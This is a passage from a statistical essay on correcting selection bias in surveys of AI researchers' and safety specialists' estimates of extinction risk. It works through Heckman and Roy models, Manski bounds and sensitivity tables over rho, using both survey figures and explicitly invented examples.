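| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Entered, not worried | 9 | 8 |
| Entered, worried | 20 | 40 |

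Let m be the number of unworried students for each one who enters, and n the same for worried students. Because the reading list affects entry only through belief, m and n are the same for both lists:

9m + 20n = 10,000

8m + 40n = 10,000

The solution is m = 1,000 and n = 50, so one in 1,000 unworried students enters the field, compared with one in 50 worried students. So 1,000 students on list A (10%) and 2,000 on list B (20%) were worried. Among the specialists, 69% of those from list A and 83% of those from list B were worried. The calculation doesn't require a normal distribution or extrapolation to a group that never enters, because some worried and some unworried students do enter.

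The correction requires many more specialists than these. If 11 unworried students on list A had entered instead of 9, which could easily happen by chance, the estimates would have been 21% and 43%. The reading list must also not help people enter the field in any other way. A student group would not work in place of the list because it introduces members to employers, and neither would a talk that ends with an advertisement for a fellowship. The specialists would also have to remember what they believed before they started work.

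The method also fails if people with certain opinions never enter the field. The lowest answer in the 2026 summit survey was 5%, whereas 42% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If almost nobody with such a low estimate goes into AI safety, we can't tell from specialists' answers how many such people there are. A few do enter, since one respondent in 2021 gave about 2%, but each of them would have to represent a very large number of people outside the field.

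D'Haultfoeuille applied the method to French schoolchildren who repeat a year. Pupils took national tests at the start of the third and sixth grades, so researchers had no score from the end of fifth grade for pupils who were held back. He used the third-grade score as the variable that affects ability. That score might also directly influence the school's decision, so he calculated bounds, which require only that a higher score never makes promotion less likely. The counterpart for AI safety would be a record of people's views on AI before they chose a career. The 2024 poll of Harvard undergraduates asked a suitable question, and a university that kept names with such answers could check a decade later who had entered the field.

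### Sceptics choose careers too

People who think the risk is low also end up in particular jobs. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice may bias downwards the estimates of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveys, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone would have a reason not to spend their life improving it. The argument came up again in a discussion of a forecasting tournament in which people with strong records of prediction gave much lower estimates than AI experts. One participant in the discussion replied that forecasters who took the risk seriously may already have left to work on AI safety. Another had noted that 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the forecasters.

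Economists call this a Roy model. Each person chooses the one of several occupations that suits them best, so every occupation has a selected workforce. Suppose that, of the 10,000 students in the example, 5% of the least worried become AI researchers, along with 3% of the middle group and 1% of the most worried. That makes 400 + 45 + 5 = 450 researchers, of whom 11% put the risk at 10% or more. The share is 20% among all the students and 89% among the 73 safety specialists. Pooling the two professions gives 22%, which is close to the 20% for all students only by coincidence. If the safety field had hired twice as many people of each kind, pooling would give 30%.

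The reply is correct, so the AI researchers' median can't be treated as the unselected figure. But it doesn't show that the two biases are equally large. Most people who become AI researchers probably do so because the work is interesting and well paid, and their opinion about extinction has little to do with it. People rarely choose AI safety without an opinion about the danger. AI researchers are also a much larger group, so they can differ less from the population they come from. On this reasoning, their average should be closer to the unselected one, but most of them haven't studied the question. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Safety specialists have studied the question, but they are more heavily selected.

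### What rejected applicants could add

Fellowship programmes and employers in AI safety have records, which surveyors lack, of both the applicants who got in and those who didn't. An analyst could use these records to fit a selection equation for the step from applying to entering. If application forms asked for a risk estimate, the analyst would also have applicants' beliefs from before the training began. Applicants might exaggerate their concern to please the selectors, so it would be better to ask on a separate form that the selectors don't see, as some employers do with questions about ethnicity.

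Rejected applicants would be most useful for measuring τ. Suppose a programme has 200 borderline applicants for its last 100 places and draws lots. Three years later it asks all 200 for a risk estimate. The winners average 20% and the losers 15%, a difference of 0.35 in log-odds. If 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers now work in the field, the extra 40 percentage points of entry produced the difference, and the effect per person who entered is 0.35/0.4, or 0.87. The standard error would be 0.71, too large to distinguish this effect from zero with one programme, but pooling the results of ten such lotteries would make it small enough.

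The programme would have to follow up rejected applicants as persistently as accepted ones. Otherwise it would add a new nonresponse problem, since a rejected applicant who has lost interest in AI risk has little reason to reply. The same follow-up would reach people who won a place, worked in the field for a while and left. Specialist surveys miss them too, and if some of them left because they had stopped believing in the danger, their absence raises the specialists' average risk estimate.

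Even a complete record of applicants would leave out people who never applied. In the example of the 10,000 students, most of the 8,000 who put the risk at 1% would be missing from it.

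## The same answers under different assumptions

Nobody has collected the records needed to estimate rho for AI safety specialists. Anyone correcting the specialists' figure today has to assume a value for rho, and the result depends heavily on that value.

### Changing rho

The median answer at the 2026 summit was 25%, or −1.10 in log-odds. Suppose that this is the specialists' average, and that the opinions of everyone who might have entered the field have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. Under the normal model, the average for that whole group is

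μ = −1.10 − 2ρλ

The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is 1.755 if 10% of the group enter the field, 2.665 if 1% do and 3.367 if 0.1% do. Only the 25% comes from a survey, and the standard deviation, entry rates and values of rho in the table are invented.

| Rho | 10% enter | 1% enter | 0.1% enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

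The choice of column is as uncertain as the choice of row, because it depends on whom the analyst counts as a potential entrant. A rho of 0.4, as in Michigan, gives 7.6% in the first column and 2.2% in the last. But the Michigan value describes students deciding whether to sit an exam, which is a poor model for choosing a career.

The standard deviation matters as much as rho, because the formula uses only their product. Half of the summit answers lay between 14% and 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 among the specialists if their log-odds follow a normal curve. Selection narrows the spread, so the standard deviation for the whole group must be larger, and it grows with rho. If 10% enter, it is 1.4 for a rho of 0.25, 1.5 for 0.5 and 1.8 for 0.75. The corrected figures are then 15%, 8% and 3%, a little higher than in the table but spread almost as widely.

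Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds would give higher figures. For example, if the log-odds have a mean equivalent to 5.4% and a standard deviation of 2, the mean probability is about 14%.

### Two models that fit the same data

With two randomly assigned groups, an analyst can estimate rho instead of assuming it, but then has to assume the shape of the relationship between replying and opinion. In an invented survey of AI authors, 8% of those sent a single invitation reply, compared with 17% of those who also get reminders. Replies average −1.13 in log-odds (24%) in the first group and −1.50 (18%) in the second.

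Under the normal model, the inverse Mills ratios are 1.858 and 1.489. The averages differ by 0.37, as do the ratios, so ρσ is 1.0. The average for all authors is therefore −1.50 − 1.49 = −2.99, or 4.8%.

If the average among respondents instead changes linearly with the response rate, the estimate is much lower. The average fell by 0.37 as the response rate rose nine percentage points, or 0.041 per point. At that pace, it would fall by a further 3.41 over the 83 points remaining to a 100% response rate, reaching log-odds of −4.91, or a probability of 0.7%.

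The straight line isn't an eccentric choice, since it came closer than the normal model to the true employment rate in Norway.

| Group | Share of authors | Normal model | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a single invitation | 8% | 24% | 24% |
| Reply only after reminders | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| Never reply | 83% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| All authors | 100% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

Each model has two unknown numbers and two averages to match, so both fit the averages exactly. Inviting more authors, however many, would make the averages more precise but would not help show which model is correct.

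The individual answers can't determine which estimate is right either. The normal model implies a particular shape for respondents' answers, so an analyst could reject it if the real answers had a different shape. But that would not show that the straight line is correct. Even a perfect description of the 17% who replied is compatible with any opinions among the other 83%, so the choice between 4.8% and 0.7% has to depend on a belief about people who never answered.

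A third group would help only if its response rate were much higher. At 12%, the two models predict averages just 0.03 apart, about half the standard error from 1,200 replies. At 60%, they predict 8.7% and 3.7%, a gap of about seven standard errors with 240 replies, which is enough to tell them apart. The analyst would still have to make an assumption about the 40% who did not reply, but there would be half as many of them.

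AI Impacts has already run a small experiment of this kind. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that put the email list in random order, offered payment to the first 1,003 people and offered nothing to the next 1,003. Payment raised participation, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The 2023 survey therefore has a randomised excluded variable, unlike the 2022 logo trials, but the groups are too small to support a correction. For example, if 15% of the group offered payment and 10% of the other group replied, the standard error of the corrected average would be about 2.1 in log-odds, and an estimate of 5% would have a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 76%.

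### Zeros, round numbers and long tails

The normal model also assumes that people's log-odds follow a smooth curve, but real answers about AI risk look different. The anonymised responses to the 2023 survey are public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* provides open-source code for analysing them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the data to compare 241 language models with the 1,321 researchers who answered the most general extinction question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, compared with 3.5% to 15.8% for the models.

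The mean exceeds the median because the answers have a long upper tail, which a normal curve in log-odds fits fairly well. Centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 2.3, the curve has its 95th percentile at 70%, as in the data, and a mean probability of about 15%, close to the actual 16.2%.

The curve fits the middle badly. It puts 37% of answers at 10% or above, but the actual share was 47%. At least half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so at most about 3% can have given an answer between 5% and 10%. People were choosing among round numbers. Another sign of this is that the 45th percentile in Katja Grace's FAQ is 5%, the same as the median. Estimating the standard deviation from the median and the share at 10% or above would give 9.9 instead of 2.3.

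The wording of a result also matters when many respondents give the same answer. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues report the share of respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but they later describe the same shares as "greater than 10%". The first must be right, because the share for the question about losing control of AI was 51% and the median was exactly 10%. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%. An analyst who applied a yes-or-no selection model to these answers could get very different results from the two definitions.

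Answers at the bottom of the scale are the hardest to handle. Since the middle 90% of answers starts at 0%, at least one researcher in twenty gave 0% or something that rounds to it. Kauk drew every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of a logarithmic axis. That works for a chart, but a Heckman correction needs a finite number in place of each 0%, and in place of each 100% that some researchers gave.

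The number used to replace answers of 0% can matter more after a correction than before it. Suppose that in the invented survey, 4% of the people who replied to a single invitation answered 0%, as did 6% of those in the group with reminders. Suppose also that the averages of −1.13 and −1.50 came from replacing each 0% with 0.1%. Using one in a million instead would move each zero from −6.9 to −13.8 in log-odds. The averages would fall to −1.41 (from 24% to 20%) and −1.91 (from 18% to 13%). The corrected figure would fall from 4.8% to 1.9%, because the correction would treat the difference in zeros between the groups as extra selection.

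An analyst can avoid picking a number by treating each answer as a range. An answer of 0% could mean anything below 0.5%, and 5% anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. The likelihood uses the probability that a person's hidden estimate falls within the range, much as the model of Lafférs and colleagues does for levels of satisfaction. This removes the infinite values, but the analyst has to guess how coarsely people round. Someone who types 50% may mean between 45% and 55%, or may have no idea.

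### What heavier tails change

In 2012 Yulia Marchenko and Marc Genton proposed a selection model in which the unrecorded causes of replying and of the outcome jointly follow a t distribution instead of Heckman's normal distribution. The t distribution is also bell-shaped, but its heavier tails make extreme values more likely. The tails get heavier as a number called the degrees of freedom gets smaller, and as that number grows without limit the model becomes Heckman's.

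Ding developed a Bayesian way to fit the model with t-distributed errors. Each person's errors still follow a normal distribution, but its width varies from person to person, and the method estimates the widths along with the other parameters. People far from the model's predictions tend to get a wide distribution, so they have less influence on the result. With four degrees of freedom, someone four standard deviations from the prediction counts about a fifth as much as someone exactly where the model expects. One researcher who answers 99.9% therefore can't move the estimate of rho as far as in the normal model.

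Heavier tails also change the extrapolation. With three degrees of freedom, the equivalents of the inverse Mills ratio are 3.20 at a response rate of 8% and 2.27 at 17%. The same two averages then give a corrected figure of 8.3%, compared with 4.8% from the normal model. When tails are heavy, the most eager 8% include some people with extreme opinions. Their influence fades quickly as more people reply, so less selection bias remains to correct once 17% have answered.

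For the specialists, heavier tails have the opposite effect. If 10% of the group enter the field and rho is 0.25, switching from a normal distribution to a t distribution with three degrees of freedom hardly changes the corrected figure, provided the standard deviation stays at 2. If only 1% enter, the corrected figure falls from 8% to 4%, because selection then depends on the far tail, where the two distributions differ most.

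An analyst can estimate from the data how heavy the tails are among respondents. But part of that heaviness comes from the analyst's decisions, because replacing 0% with one in a million creates a cluster about five standard deviations below the centre. The t distribution is also symmetrical and smooth, so it doesn't account for the heaps of answers at 5% and 10%.

### Dropping the assumptions

The economist Charles Manski approached the problem from the other end, by asking what the data show if we assume nothing about the missing people. Take the 2024 survey of AI authors, in which 10% of the people contacted replied. According to Portfolio, 51% of those who answered an extinction question gave at least 10%. If every nonrespondent would have answered below 10%, the share for the whole list would be

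0.10 × 0.51 = 5.1%

If every nonrespondent would have given 10% or more, it would be

0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 = 95.1%

The true share must lie between about 5% and 95%. In general, if r is the response rate and q is the share among respondents, the bounds are rq and rq + (1 − r). The distance between them is 1 − r, the share of people who did not respond, so sending more invitations at the same response rate would not narrow it.

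Bounds on the average probability are just as wide. The average answer in 2024 was 18.2%, but the average for the whole list could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. The average log-odds has no bounds, because the missing people could have given answers arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. The median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the list is missing.

These bounds allow for very strange behaviour. For the share to be 5%, every worried author must have replied but only about one in twenty of the others, a nineteenfold difference. The bounds still help measure how much of any narrower claim comes from assumptions. If 51% of respondents give 10% or more, the organisers would need a 98% response rate to establish, without assumptions, that at least half of all authors do, and a 49% response rate to establish that at least a quarter do.

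### Weak assumptions that narrow the range

One way to tighten the bounds is to limit how much replying can depend on opinion. Suppose people who put the risk at 10% or more are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. If q is their share among respondents, their share of the whole list is

q / (q + k(1 − q))

The table applies this to the 51%, letting the difference run in either direction up to the stated limit.

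| Largest difference in response rate | Share of authors giving 10% or more |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 1.5-fold | 41–61% |
| Twofold | 34–68% |
| Threefold | 26–76% |
| No limit | 5–95% |

In the first row, the answers are assumed to be missing at random, and the last row is Manski's worst case. Lee and Liu cite a 2013 paper by Patrick Kline and Andres Santos that orders assumptions in this way to show where a conclusion fails. The claim that at least a quarter of the authors give 10% or more still holds with a threefold difference in either direction, but the claim that a majority do fails with only a small difference.

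An analyst might assume only the direction of the selection bias. If worried people are at least as likely to reply as others, a condition called monotone selection, the share in the whole list can't exceed 51%, and the range narrows from 5–95% to 5–51%. In the invented survey, a similar assumption is that worry falls steadily as people become more reluctant to reply. People who never reply then average at most 14%, the average among those who needed reminders, so the average for all authors is at most 14.5%. The data give no lower limit, and both the normal model and the straight line satisfy the assumption.

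The obvious guess about the direction of selection bias can be wrong, as it was for earnings in Norway. The 2023 survey of AI authors also gives little reason to assume a direction. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part, according to AI Impacts. Of those who took part, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

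Economists also use "monotone selection" for the assumption that an incentive never discourages anyone from responding. Lee and Liu use a version of it to bound the answers of people they call always-takers, who would respond whatever they were offered.

In the invented survey, the always-takers are the 8% who reply to a single invitation. They must make up 8/17, or 47%, of the replies in the group with reminders, but the analyst can't tell which 47%. They could be anyone from the least worried 47% to the most worried 47%. If answers in that group have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the always-takers' average after reminders is somewhere between 4% and 55%.

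Their average without reminders was 24%, so these bounds are compatible with reminders having no effect on anyone's answer, but also with a large effect in either direction. An effect of 0.1 in log-odds can seriously distort the correction, so the bounds are a weak check. They would be narrower if the two response rates were closer together, but the excluded variable would then be weaker.

### Reporting the answer for each rho

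The statistician John Copas recommended a compromise between a single corrected figure and bounds of 5% to 95%. Because the data determine rho poorly, the analyst fixes it at a series of values and reports the corrected figure for each. Readers can then apply their own view of how strong the selection is.

For a simple average that doesn't use the experts' recorded traits, the calculation needs only the answers, the response rate and a standard deviation, so anyone can do it with the public 2023 data. The median answer to the general extinction question was 5%, and 15% of the people contacted replied. The results below treat the median as the average in log-odds and use a standard deviation of 2.

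| Rho | Corrected figure |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.9% |
| −0.1 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |

Rho is easier to interpret as a difference in response rates. Paul Christiano's 1.5-fold and threefold differences correspond to a rho of about 0.16 and 0.44. A 1.5-fold difference in either direction gives a range of 3% to 8%, and if worried people were three times as likely to respond, the estimate would be 1.3%. The sampling error from 1,321 answers is much smaller, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 5.5%, so a conventional margin of error leaves out most of the uncertainty.

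The table still relies on the normal curve, but at this response rate the curve matters less than rho. Replacing it with a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation changes the figure for a rho of 0.44 from 1.3% to 1.5%. The shape of the curve made a much bigger difference in the two-group example because the analyst also used it to estimate rho.

Readers can also calculate the rho needed to overturn a conclusion. Lowering the authors' 5% to 1% would take a rho of 0.53, which implies a stronger link between opinion and replying than Christiano's threefold difference. Lowering the specialists' 25% to 5% would take a rho of only 0.35 if 1% of potential entrants joined the field, or 0.27 if 0.1% did. Both values are below the 0.45 in the earlier example, where belief itself draws people into the field. Selection that strong could explain the entire gap between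 the specialists and the AI authors, even if both groups had heard the same arguments and judged them in the same way.
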